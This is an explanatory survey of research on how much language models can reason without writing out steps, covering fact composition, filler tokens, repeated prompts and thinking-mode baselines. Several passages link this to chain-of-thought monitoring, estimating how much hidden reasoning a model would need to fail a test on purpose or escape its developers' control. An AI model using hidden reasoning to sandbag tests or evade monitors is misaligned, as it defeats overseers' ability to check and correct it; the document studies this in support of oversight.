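Astra often succeeded with chains that Sol could hardly answer. Each score comes from 20 or 50 attempts at a single question, so the difference between 70% and 62% means little. Surnames usually have four to ten letters, which makes a lucky guess fairly likely and might explain Sol's 30%. Luck is a less likely explanation for Astra's results. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle four or five steps, including some rather obscure facts, and that Sol can handle two or three.

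Astra's design may partly explain this. Fortune (2026) describes reports that it is a looped transformer, which sends tokens through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. A loop would address the problem of layer order. If the network finds a bridge in layer 20 and the next fact is in layer 10, the bridge can reach layer 10 on the next loop, much as it did when researchers fed late activity back into early layers. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) studies looped transformers because ordinary ones often fail to combine the facts they store. A fixed number of loops still gives a fixed depth, so the theorems on long lists of shuffles would still apply.

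The machine-learning writer Raschka is less impressed by the loop, because the extra layers of a larger model also add hidden computation before the next token. OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence. Subramani doesn't consider that an explanation, since something in the network must carry out the additional steps. The argument from layer order gives a reason to expect more from a loop than from the same amount of computation in new layers, because only a loop can bring the answer to the first step back to facts stored in layers the network has already passed through. Settling this would require comparing models that are identical except for the loop, and Subramani's two models differ in too many other ways.

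### When a model knows both facts

Balesni and colleagues' models knew each fact and combined them correctly in writing, but failed when they had to answer directly. Their success in writing shows that they understood the question. A habit of answering too quickly can't explain the failure, because the test required an immediate answer. An unfamiliar format is also unlikely to be the cause, since training had included thousands of direct answers to questions of the same form. The remaining explanation is a narrow version of the inability reading, that these models could not combine these facts in a single pass.

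The result does not hold even for all the other facts that the same models know. Llama 3 8B failed completely when both facts were invented, but answered about a fifth of the questions correctly when one was familiar. Anyone who says that a model can't combine facts therefore has to specify which facts and how the model learned them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that earlier studies had also found such failures to vary between subjects and test conditions.

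Llama used the fact about Hay's birthplace without difficulty as soon as Hay's name was in the text. It had trouble getting from Russ to the birthplace without that name. One could say that a model doesn't really know a fact it can't use without writing, but this would hide the difference between the two cases and wrongly suggest teaching Llama the birthplace again.

Newer models have undermined general claims about what language models cannot do. In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would continue to struggle to combine facts unless they wrote out the steps. As a test, he asked whether any model would be able by 2026 to add uranium's atomic number to the mathematician Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly in all 128 attempts. Their success at adding recalled numbers also makes it hard to argue that the difficulty Allen-Zhu and Li found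 in the models they tested is inherent to language models.

A claim about this limit needs to name the model and the questions as well as the date. Opus 4.5 is newer than Opus 4 but did worse on Greenblatt's two-step questions, possibly because it is a smaller model (it costs a third as much). Switching to a set of better-known facts raised Opus 4's score from 31% to 52% but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 60% to 53%. A specific result, such as "GPT-4 answered 9.7% of Greenblatt's two-step questions directly", will remain true as new models appear. The general claim that language models cannot do two-step reasoning without writing was already too broad when Llama answered questions about Scala.

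Balesni and colleagues chose these questions because a firm limit would have made oversight easier, since a model that couldn't combine even two facts silently would probably have to write out any complicated harmful plan. They now recommend testing monitors on models that carry out whole tasks, partly because the facts needed for a harmful plan may already be in the prompt, where models combine them more easily. Subramani guesses that a model would need at most about three steps of hidden reasoning to fail a test on purpose in a simple way, and many more to escape its developers' control. If that is roughly right, Astra can already do enough hidden reasoning to fail a test this way.

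## Filler text and repeated questions: more computation without written steps

Counting to 300 helped some models on competition problems and multi-step factual questions, so part of the benefit of a chain of thought might come from the extra tokens rather than their content.

### How a meaningless token can help

A transformer runs all its layers at every position, even one that holds only a dot, and later positions can use the results through attention. But each position can draw only on itself and the text before it, so the network processes the first words of a question without the rest. When the model answers directly, only the last few positions can draw on the whole question. Placing three hundred numbers after the question adds several hundred more such positions, which the network can use to work on different parts of the problem at the same time.

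Filler doesn't let the model carry out more steps in sequence. The next token is another dot regardless of what the network has just computed, so no result is fed back into the first layer, as "740" is when the model writes it out.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman's *Let's Think Dot by Dot* tests this on a task that suits filler, a version of the standard 3SUM problem. The task is to decide whether any three codes in a list add up to 00 when they are added digit by digit without carrying. For the codes 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because 73 and 27 give 90, and adding 10 gives 00. A network can assign each of the six pairs to its own dot. One layer adds up each pair, the next checks for a third code that brings the sum to 00, and the answer position checks whether any dot has a match. Twelve codes make 66 pairs but need no more layers, because each pair can be checked independently.

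The researchers trained small transformers, with four layers and 34 million parameters, on three-digit codes. When each problem contained six codes, the networks learned the task with or without dots. When each contained twelve, accuracy was 100% with dots and 66%, close to chance, without them, even though the networks without dots trained for five times as many steps. The dots also held results needed for the answer. When the researchers froze a trained network and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots, 60% of the dots were enough for 98% accuracy.

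But the networks learned to use the dots only with special training, in which half of the examples had the sums of the pairs written out in place of the dots. Networks that trained on dots alone, with fourteen codes, stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. Another set of examples contained reasoning closer to a person's, which compared the first digits and continued only with the triples that passed. Networks trained with these examples failed to learn to use the dots in eight of nine runs. Each step in such reasoning depends on the one before, which filler can't support. Pfau and colleagues therefore thought that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, since ordinary text seldom contains examples of methods that split into independent parts.

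The four-layer network failed to handle twelve codes directly after ordinary training, but as with long multiplication, other weights might succeed. The known theoretical bound would allow a transformer with 10 million parameters to handle lists of up to 10,000, though Pfau and colleagues consider that figure unrealistically generous.

### What the theorems allow

However it is trained, a transformer given a polynomial amount of filler cannot solve problems outside TC⁰, the class that fixed-depth circuits with majority gates can solve. The proof slightly extends the one for direct answers, which imitates the network with a circuit. Adding n² dots to an input of n tokens makes the circuit wider but no deeper, and its size is still polynomial in n. So if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a transformer with filler cannot compose arbitrarily long lists of five-object shuffles, but one that writes about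 n steps can.

In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved conversely that a transformer of fixed depth can solve every problem in TC⁰ if it has enough blank tokens. Their proof starts from an older result that the problems in TC⁰ are those that can be defined with a particular kind of logical formula. Each formula is a statement about positions in the input, written using "for some", "for every" and "for most pairs". For example, the 3SUM question can be written as "for some positions i, j and k, the three codes add up to zero".

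On an input with n positions, a formula with k variables has n^k ways of assigning positions to them. The construction gives each assignment its own blank token, and each layer works out one more level of the formula for all the assignments at once. With one token per code, 3SUM on twelve codes would need 12³ = 1,728 blank tokens. The method with pairs needs far fewer, but the general construction works for any formula. The proof relies on idealised attention, much like the earlier proofs about chain of thought.

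According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), networks that store numbers with a fixed number of bits can use a polynomial amount of filler to solve exactly the problems in AC⁰, the smaller class without majority gates. Writing about n steps provably lets such networks solve some problems outside AC⁰, which no polynomial amount of filler can do.

### Greenblatt's experiment

In an early test on a large model in 2022, a row of dots did not improve LaMDA's performance. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues and, separately, Kshitij Sachan found that filler generally did not help commercial models on standard question sets. In 2025, Greenblatt tested newer models in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*.

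One of the two datasets consisted of 3,000 computer-generated arithmetic expressions, such as this one in Python notation, where // means division rounded down:

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

The answer is 2,034. Five of the six operations must happen in order, starting with −35 × 23, and the other, 77 − (−56), can happen in parallel. Filler can't shorten that sequence, but it might give the network more computation to use on each multiplication.

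The other dataset was the 907 competition problems. About 600 came from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle schools, and most of the rest from little-known Hungarian contests. Greenblatt collected these because Opus 4.5 could directly answer 80% to 90% of the problems in several better-known sets and did as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones, which strongly suggests memorisation. On the new set, its accuracy fell as the problems got harder. Some of the new problems may still have been in its training data, and Greenblatt expects more than 2% of the answers in the set to be wrong or garbled.

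In each prompt, Greenblatt gave the model ten solved examples and told it to reply with just the number, with "no explanation, no words, no reasoning". The prompt then included the problem once, several times, or with a sequence of counting numbers described as "extra space to process the problem before answering". For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also began the reply with "Answer:". This was not possible with other companies' models, so Greenblatt put "Answer:" at the end of the request, which constrains the reply less.

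Showing Opus 4.5 each competition problem five times raised its score from 45.2% to 51.2%, and filler text counting to 300 raised it by about as much. Each method added about 50 solved problems. Letting the model write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning raised the score to 90.6%, a gain about eight times as large.

The results for other models varied a good deal:

| Model | Competition: direct | With count | Repeated | Arithmetic: direct | With count | Repeated |
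|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1–47.1% | 53.3% | 53.7% | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% | 16.2% | 15.0% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.8% |

The repeated prompts stated each competition problem five times and each arithmetic problem ten times. The filler text was a count to 300 for the competition problems and to 100 for the arithmetic. Neither method measurably helped GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.1 did slightly worse. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the earliest model to show a gain, so the ability had gone unnoticed for well over a year.

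Counting as filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score by 21 points, although repeating the expression raised it by 15. Greenblatt does not explain the drop. The model may have mixed up the filler and the problem, since both consisted of numbers, but counting did not lower its score on the competition problems, which also contain many numbers. Very long counts also did some harm, as when GPT-4.1's arithmetic score fell from 15.8% to 11.0% with a count to 1,000.

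Repeating the problem usually helped at least as much as counting, and weaker models such as Qwen3 235B gained more from it. This may be because every word in the second copy comes after a complete statement of the problem, so the network can process "a triangle" using the earlier information that the question asks for its area. Filler positions also follow the full question, but the network must first copy into them the information it will process there.

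### More room, or a different reading of the request?

A model might treat a long count, or five copies of the same problem, as a sign that the asker wants a careful answer. Filler would then work like any other change of wording. A commenter raised this objection, and Greenblatt tested it on Opus 4.5 by changing what the prompt said about the filler:

| Prompt for Opus 4.5 | Score on the competition problems |
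|---|---|
| Count to 300, described as extra space | 51.1% |
| Count to 300, described as a distraction | 51.1% |
| Count to 300, not mentioned | 50.4% |
| Extra space promised, but no count | 45.8% |

The promise had almost no effect, while the count added five or six points however the prompt described it. Dots and dummy Latin text did about as well as numbers. Opus 4.5 was clearly not responding to the description, but these results don't show whether the tokens helped by giving it room to compute or in some other way.

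In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked inside two models whose weights are public, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek's score from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. Filler placed before the question did not help. If filler worked as a general signal to take care, it could have helped there too, but a model can't compute anything about a question it hasn't read yet.

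Brauer and colleagues also asked the model for sums of two recalled facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6), and translated its internal activity at each dot into the number it most resembled. The first fact tended to appear at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer when the model answered correctly. When it answered wrongly, both facts were usually there but the sum was missing.

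To test whether the model uses the numbers found above the dots, the researchers swapped the activity there between questions. Suppose one question asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 128, and another asks for Tesla's plus 93, which is 179. If the answer depends on what the dots hold, moving the activity above the dots from Tesla's question into Mozart's should push the model towards 179. Across 500 such pairs, the other question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th among the tokens the model might produce next, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. This is strong evidence that these models compute with the filler on this task, though the model evidently still drew on the original question too.

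Other results are harder to explain by extra computation. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B, including animal names, digits of pi and random tokens. When the prompt for a four-digit multiplication contained no solved examples, some filler raised the score even after the researchers had blocked the filler positions from reading the question, so the network can't have been multiplying at those positions. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens may have changed how the network spread its attention. The kinds of filler that did the most harm without examples also helped the most with five or ten. This is hard to explain by extra room for computation alone, since every kind gave about the same amount.

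Filler can also change the form of the reply. Lists of animals, fruits or colours cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from about 90% to nearly zero, because the model again stopped using the short answer format. A count to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's arithmetic score by 11 points. Claude Opus 4.6's score seemed to rise more, from 61.7% to 91.7%, but the researchers could not write the start of its replies, as they could for Opus 4.5, and discarding the replies that contained working may have distorted the score.

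Whether a model can use filler therefore depends on the task. With filler, DeepSeek V3 showed no significant gain on Greenblatt's arithmetic and gained about two points on the competition problems, but its score on the equations nearly doubled. The models that failed in 2023 might have succeeded on a different task. Small transformers needed purpose-made examples to learn to use filler, and nobody has explained how large models acquired the skill. Baherwani and colleagues tried to strengthen it in Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning and with training on examples, but neither produced a benefit from filler that lasted into testing.

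Opus 4.5 solved some problems without written reasoning when filler was added, though it had failed them without filler. For these problems, even the narrow claim that the model can't solve them without written reasoning is false. Describing a test as "without written reasoning" is therefore incomplete unless the description also gives the number of tokens between the question and the answer. A long question also provides some room for computation, so two tests that both require an immediate answer can allow different amounts of it.

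### How hard a problem can a model solve in its head?

Percentages depend on the test's difficulty, so Greenblatt also estimated a time horizon, the length of problem that a model gets right half the time. Length here is the time a typical student who qualifies for the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, would need to solve the problem. With five repeats of the question and no written reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take such a student three to four minutes. It correctly counted the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (7 × 5 × 3 = 105), but failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11 (there are eight).

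Opus 4.5 estimated how long each problem would take a student, but no students were timed, and the estimates may partly reflect what is hard for language models. Greenblatt distrusts estimates below half a minute. The estimates are more useful for comparing conditions on the same problems than for measuring human effort. For models that benefit from repetition, repeating the problem lengthened the time horizon by about 0.4 doublings, or a factor of 2^0.4 ≈ 1.3. That would put Opus 4.5's time horizon at roughly two to three minutes when it sees the problem only once.

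Newer models have gained far more than that. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, states that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most six minutes for the models the institute had tested before. These times are estimates too, but only very large errors could account for a sevenfold difference.

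Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without writing when they are better at predicting text after pretraining, and that some architecture changes also help. One such change may be the loop that Astra reportedly contains. According to *Looped Transformers* (2026), filler adds workspace, while running the same layers again adds sequential steps. If the reports about Astra are right, some of its lead over Opus 4.5 may come from these extra steps, which Opus 4.5 could not have gained from filler such as counting.

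## Models told not to reason: how hard it is to measure ability without it

To get most of the direct answers scored in the tests on multiplication, linked facts and filler text, testers either wrote the start of the model's reply or discarded replies that contained working. Many published comparisons do neither. Their testers ask for the answer alone, perhaps after switching thinking mode off, and record the score as the model's accuracy without reasoning.

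That score can badly mislead. Lei and colleagues gave the school math problems in GSM8K to two Qwen models with thinking mode off and the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, solved 90.0%, while Qwen3-32B, which is eight times as large, solved 44.4%. But Qwen3-4B wrote more than a bare answer every time, whereas Qwen3-32B gave a bare answer 93% of the time, so the scores don't show that the smaller model is better at arithmetic without written steps. When Lei and colleagues wrote the start of each reply themselves, on a mix of GSM8K and harder competition problems, the larger model did better, solving 33.6% to the smaller model's 18.6%.

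The same instruction had very different effects on the five models whose thinking mode they could switch off completely:

| Model | Bare answers on GSM8K when told not to reason | Change in accuracy from the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | +0.1 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | +0.9 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | −25.1 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | −49.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 points |

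The instruction not to reason lowered accuracy only in the models that followed it. The differences between these five scores therefore mostly reflect how well each model followed the instruction, rather than its ability without reasoning.

### Thinking inertia

Lei and colleagues call this persistence of written reasoning "thinking inertia". Reply length doesn't reliably show it, because a long reply may only restate the question and a short one may contain a crucial equation. They therefore used three measures.

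The empty-thinking rate is the share of replies that contain nothing except the answer, so even "The correct answer is: B" doesn't count as empty. The relevance score measures how similar any text before the answer is to the question. An embedding model turns each into a vector (a list of numbers), and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, or zero if there is no text before the answer. On a question about American military spending, "The correct answer is:" scored 0.31, and a sentence giving the actual share of GDP scored 0.90. Relevant text may not contain any reasoning, so the explicit inference rate is the share of replies in which GPT-5.5 finds at least one reasoning step, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. Five human annotators labelled 600 replies and agreed with GPT-5.5 98.8% of the time on whether a reply contained reasoning.

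The researchers used six settings. In one, thinking mode was on. In the other five it was off, and the model received:

- no further instruction;
- "Think step by step";
- permission for a very short lead-in but no explanation;
- the instruction to answer without any reasoning;
- a reply that already began "The answer is" and opened a box for the result.

Six models answered yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open questions. The open questions were all mathematics problems with no answer options. The researchers could write the beginning of the reply for only four of the models.

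| | Yes or no | Multiple choice | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with explicit reasoning, thinking off (six models) | 5% | 46% | 99.7% |
| The same, when told not to reason | 0.1% | 5% | 62% |
| Accuracy, thinking off (four models) | 83.9% | 77.7% | 83.8% |
| Accuracy, when told not to reason | 83.9% | 72.7% | 71.6% |
| Accuracy, when the tester began the reply | 74.7% | 59.9% | 32.8% |

With thinking mode switched off, the models still reasoned about open-ended questions almost as often, but they did it in the ordinary reply. Telling them not to reason reduced both this reasoning and their accuracy. Accuracy fell by far the most when the researchers wrote the start of the reply themselves and scored only the first boxed answer.

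These columns differ in subject as well as format, since the yes-or-no questions tested reading and general knowledge. To separate the two, Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions that had numerical answers. In one version Qwen3-32B had to say whether a proposed answer was correct, and in another it had to produce the number without any options. With thinking mode off, 87% of its replies to the original questions contained reasoning, compared with 37% when it checked a proposed answer and 90% when it produced the number. The format therefore affected how often the model reasoned, even on the same problem. The model's accuracy was about the same on the original questions (77.8%) and the yes-or-no versions (78.9%), but the yes-or-no score is less impressive because guessing would get half of those questions right.

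Whether a model writes out its reasoning also depends on the subject. On the four-option questions of the exam benchmark MMLU, again with thinking mode off and no further instruction, Qwen3-32B gave only an answer to 95.5% of humanities questions but to just 36.4% of those in science, technology and mathematics. Models may write out steps when they need them, or they may do so from habit, since worked solutions are common in the mathematics they train on. How often a model writes doesn't show which explanation is right. The accuracy it loses when it stops writing is better evidence, and on open questions that loss was large.

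### How the baseline changes the measured gain

Researchers measure the benefit of chain of thought by subtracting a model's accuracy when it answers directly, called the baseline, from its accuracy when it reasons first. The difference shrinks if the model also reasons in the baseline, and Ariel and colleagues measured by how much.

The researchers tested 29 models with published weights and up to 35 billion parameters, and later added six larger ones and the commercial flagship Qwen4-Max. All had thinking mode off. Each model answered the same questions with chain of thought, without it when asked to answer directly, and without it when forced to, with forced answers limited to 16 tokens. The questions came from GSM8K, the competition problems of MATH-500 and the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. To test their findings, the researchers held back a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, which asks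 about facts spread over several Wikipedia passages. Some of its answers are long names, so they raised the limit to 64 tokens. Small changes in wording can affect a score, so they averaged over 24 prompt templates.

A requested answer counted as long if it ran past 16 tokens, which is more than a forced answer allows. On average across the 29 models, 43% of requested answers were long on each of the two mathematics benchmarks, and 32% were long on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the share of long answers ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model.

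A long answer may not contain any reasoning, so a language model checked a sample of 2,525 answers for reasoning steps that the question did not already state. It found such steps in 68% of the long answers on MATH-500 and 63% on GSM8K, but in no more than 1% of the short answers on any benchmark. Every long mathematics answer from Qwen4-Max in the sample contained at least one.

The wording of the request had a large effect on how often the models gave long answers. When the researchers gave no instruction about working, every model answered every GSM8K question at length. When they forbade working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers were still long. Average accuracy on forced answers varied only from 22.8% to 25.1% across all six wordings.

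### Correcting for unrequested reasoning

On MATH-500, Qwen4-Max scored 2.7 points higher with reasoning than when it was asked to answer without it, and 16.0 points higher than when it was forced to answer without it. If the gains differ because the model reasoned even when asked not to, it should be possible to calculate one gain from the other.

Let C be accuracy with chain of thought, F accuracy with forced answers, R accuracy with requested answers, and w the share of requested answers that are long. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain of thought and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Then

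R ≈ wC + (1 − w)F, and so C − R ≈ (1 − w)(C − F).

The gain over requested answers should therefore be roughly the gain over forced answers multiplied by the share of answers that were not long. Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the questions, so the estimate is (1 − 0.79) × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points. The measured gain over requested answers was 2.7 points, so the long answers account for most of the difference between that and the 16.0-point gain over forced answers.

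The estimate is slightly too high, perhaps because models tend to write more on harder questions. If reasoning also helps most on those questions, it helps less than average on the questions that got short answers. The assumption about long answers is also only roughly true. Across the 29 models on MATH-500, long requested answers were correct 38.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for chain of thought and 17.7% for forced answers on the same questions.

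On HotpotQA the correction didn't help. A long answer there is often just a long name, and only 20% of the long answers contained reasoning. Chain of thought also added a median of only 0.7 points, so there was little to correct. On BIG-Bench Hard the correction worked only when the scorer accepted right answers in the wrong format. A strict scorer marked many short requested answers wrong because they left out the box, which lowered requested accuracy for a reason unrelated to reasoning.

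### Which model gains more?

Models differ greatly in how much they reason unasked, and this can reverse a comparison of how much they gain from reasoning. For example, a hypothetical model A never reasons unless asked, and scores 30% when forced to answer directly and 70% with chain of thought. It would gain 40 points over either forced or requested answers. Model B also scores 30% when forced, but it scores 90% with chain of thought and writes out its working for three quarters of the questions when asked for the answer alone. It would gain 60 points over forced answers, more than model A, but by the formula above only about 15 over requested ones, less than model A.

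Ariel and colleagues compared every pair among their 29 models. Changing only the baseline reversed which model gained more in 18% of pairs on BIG-Bench Hard, 20% on GSM8K and 21% on MATH-500. Some of these pairs had nearly equal gains, so a small change could swap them. But on MATH-500, the order also reversed in 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains differed by more than five points under both baselines. Changing the prompt template had much less effect, and two random templates ordered 92% to 96% of pairs the same way. On MATH-500, the correction reduced misordered pairs from 84 to 24, out of 406.

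Whether general claims about reasoning hold also depends on the baseline. One such claim, from the prompting studies of 2022, is that larger models gain more from reasoning. Ariel and colleagues tested it on eight series of models, each from one developer and in several sizes. On MATH-500, the claim held in seven series when the baseline was requested answers, but in only four when it was forced answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six series with requested answers and all eight with forced ones.

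The measured effect of adding solved examples can even change sign, depending on whether answers are requested or forced. When the researchers put five GSM8K questions with bare answers before the real one, accuracy fell by 5.7 points on requested answers but rose by 2.9 on forced answers. The fall happened because the examples nearly stopped the models from writing out working, cutting the share of long answers from 44% to 4%, and not because the models had become worse at arithmetic. This is some reassurance about Wei and colleagues' 2022 results, because their baseline also used examples with bare answers, which probably kept most of PaLM's replies short.

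The choice of baseline affects which models seem worth paying to run with chain of thought. Suppose a company can afford it for only a third of its models and will ask the rest for bare answers. If it picks the third with the largest gains over forced answers on MATH-500, those models will gain an average of 13.2 points less than the best possible third would, because the company will be paying for reasoning in models that would have reasoned even when asked for bare answers. Applying the correction first reduces the loss to 0.8 points.

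### Does forcing an answer understate what a model can do?

Forced answers, like requested ones, may give a misleading score. A model that has learned to work through problems may have had little practice at continuing a reply that starts inside an answer box. A poor result could then come from the unfamiliar format rather than from a limit on what the model can do in a single pass.

Some of the drop in scores is clearly due to format. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave no usable answer in the first box in a third of the replies that Lei and colleagues began for it. On one question it left the box empty and then wrote "no, because Hawaii is a U.S. state, not a territory". This was marked wrong because only the box was scored.

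Formatting failures explain most of the fall on yes-or-no questions, from 83.9% to 74.7%. DeepSeek left the answer box unusable in 28% of its yes-or-no replies. The two conditions used different mixes of questions, but when the three Qwen models' published scores are weighted to the same mix, their accuracy fell by about one point or less. Format can't be the main cause of the fall on open questions. The Qwen models produced only two unusable boxes in about 17,000 replies, yet their average accuracy on open questions fell from about 83% with thinking mode off to 31%.

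A better check for disruption is to take questions that a model answers briefly without being forced to, and test whether beginning its reply for it lowers its accuracy on them. In Ariel and colleagues' data, the median model's accuracy on the same MATH-500 questions differed by only 0.1 points between requested short answers and forced ones. On GSM8K, the forced answers were 3.4 points more accurate. The other study allows a similar check with Qwen3-32B, which gave a bare answer to 99% of multiple-choice questions when told not to reason. Beginning its reply lowered its accuracy on them by only about one point.

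Solved examples should also make the situation more familiar, and they raised forced accuracy by an average of 2.9 points on GSM8K and 5.7 on BIG-Bench Hard. Unfamiliarity therefore seems to lower accuracy, but by far less than the gap between forced answers and chain of thought. GPT-5.4 supports this, since it gave a bare answer to every GSM8K question without anyone beginning its reply, and its accuracy still fell by 22.7 points.

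Some models differ from the average. Qwen3.6-35B seldom wrote out working on MATH-500 when asked for the answer alone, yet it scored 36.2% that way and 50.7% when forced to answer directly, even when the scorer ignored formatting. Qwen3.5-122B rose from 46.3% to 55.9%. Simply asking these two models for the answer alone therefore understated what they could do without working, and nobody has explained why. Examples in the prompt can also matter far more for a single model than on average, as they did for Qwen3.5-397B on four-digit multiplication.

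A forced answer can also contain a little written reasoning. Qwen3-235B once wrote "170 + 23 − 20 − 13 = 160" inside the box, and Ariel and colleagues' limit of 16 tokens leaves room for a similar short calculation.

The evidence is weakest on hard problems, where it matters most. If a model writes out its working on such a problem even when told not to, testers have no short, unforced answer to compare with the forced one. The forced reply may be the start of a calculation that the tester has cut off. On one question about a crab and a king-sized mattress, Qwen3-235B filled the box with "yes", then compared the crab's leg span with the mattress and corrected itself to "no". This looks like a real difference between answering immediately and answering after writing, but the forced opening may also have made the model answer prematurely.

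Disruption probably lowers some scores on forced answers, but usually by only a few points. It can't plausibly explain a 50-point fall in models that filled in the box correctly and did well on easier formats. It could explain much of a five-point gap, so a tester who wants to claim a small benefit from reasoning should try more than one opening and include examples.

### Reasoning models with thinking skipped

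*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict all this. It tested models trained to reason at length, such as those based on DeepSeek's R1, by filling in the thinking part with a sentence saying that they had finished, so that they went straight to their replies. Under the same token limit, the models were more accurate when they skipped the thinking than when they kept it.

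But these models still write out a solution between the thinking part and the answer. Ma and colleagues removed the long exploration, with its false starts and checks, and left this shorter chain of thought in place. Their result shows that long thinking can be wasteful, but it doesn't show whether the models could answer without writing out a solution first.

*AdaptThink* (2025) left the thinking part empty and found that thinking helped notably only on challenging problems, while skipping it could be better on simpler ones. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) found that when a prompt suppresses the thinking part, models can put reasoning steps back into their replies. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes work by Zhu and colleagues on models told to skip thinking. Some replies gave the answer directly. In others the model resumed thinking,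 either closing it with a second end-of-thinking marker or continuing without one.

Ariel and colleagues' results for eight models with a thinking switch, seven of them from Qwen, show how much of the benefit remains when the switch is off:

| Condition | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off, forced answer | 43.1% | 39.6% |
| Thinking off, asked for the answer alone | 56.6% | 53.3% |
| Thinking off, asked to reason step by step | 95.5% | 90.2% |
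| Thinking on | 84.6% | 85.5% |

With thinking mode off, these models scored more than twice as high when asked to reason in the ordinary reply as when forced to answer without reasoning. They also scored higher than in thinking mode, because thinking mode hit a limit of about 30,000 tokens on 11% to 13% of questions and the researchers counted those replies as wrong. Models that rarely hit the limit scored about the same on GSM8K in thinking mode as with step-by-step reasoning, and scored higher on MATH-500 in thinking mode.

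"Thinking off" and "without reasoning" therefore describe quite different tests. Thinking mode appears to add over 40 points if a developer compares the first and last rows, but nothing if they compare the last two.

### Which models still let testers switch thinking off

As of December 2026, outside testers can't run most of these comparisons on the newest flagship models. The developers' documentation gives the following settings:

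| Developer | No setting that turns thinking off | Thinking can be off |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-5.6 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |

Anthropic lets users turn thinking off on Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5 only if the effort setting, which controls how much work the model puts into a reply, is "high" or lower. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejects the "disabled" setting, but another setting removes thinking before the reply, so a tester who gives the model no tools can get much the same result. OpenAI still accepts a reasoning effort of "none" on GPT-5.6, but not on the four GPT-6 models in the table. In Google's *Gemini thinking*, the lowest level for Gemini 4 Argon is "low". Some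 of Google's smaller models offer "minimal", which Lei and colleagues treated as nearly off.

Telling a model not to think is less reliable than a setting that turns thinking off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that Claude Fable 5.1 usually followed a line such as "answer directly without deliberating", but that in Anthropic's tests such a line did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. Anthropic advises developers to delete these lines and lower the effort setting instead. As with Anthropic's other recent models, testers also can't force an immediate answer by writing the start of the model's reply themselves.

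A tight token limit doesn't solve the problem either. Anthropic and Google, like OpenAI, count thinking tokens towards the limit, so a tester who copied Ariel and colleagues' cap of 16 tokens could end up scoring empty answers.

Models still answer some questions without thinking. The newest ones adjust how long they think to the question, and may not think at all on a simple request. When they don't, Anthropic's interface returns no thinking block. OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens each reply used. Subramani relied on that count when testing GPT-6 Astra on linked facts, and had no replies to discard for using reasoning tokens.

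If a model thinks about some of the questions in a test, scoring only the replies it gave without thinking would bias the result. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions without thinking and gets 38 of them right. Its accuracy without thinking would be 95%, but only on those 40 questions, which are probably the easier ones. Counting the other 60 as failures would give 38%, which is just as misleading, because the model might have answered many of them correctly if it had been unable to think. Nobody outside the company can find out how many, because they have no way to stop the model from thinking.

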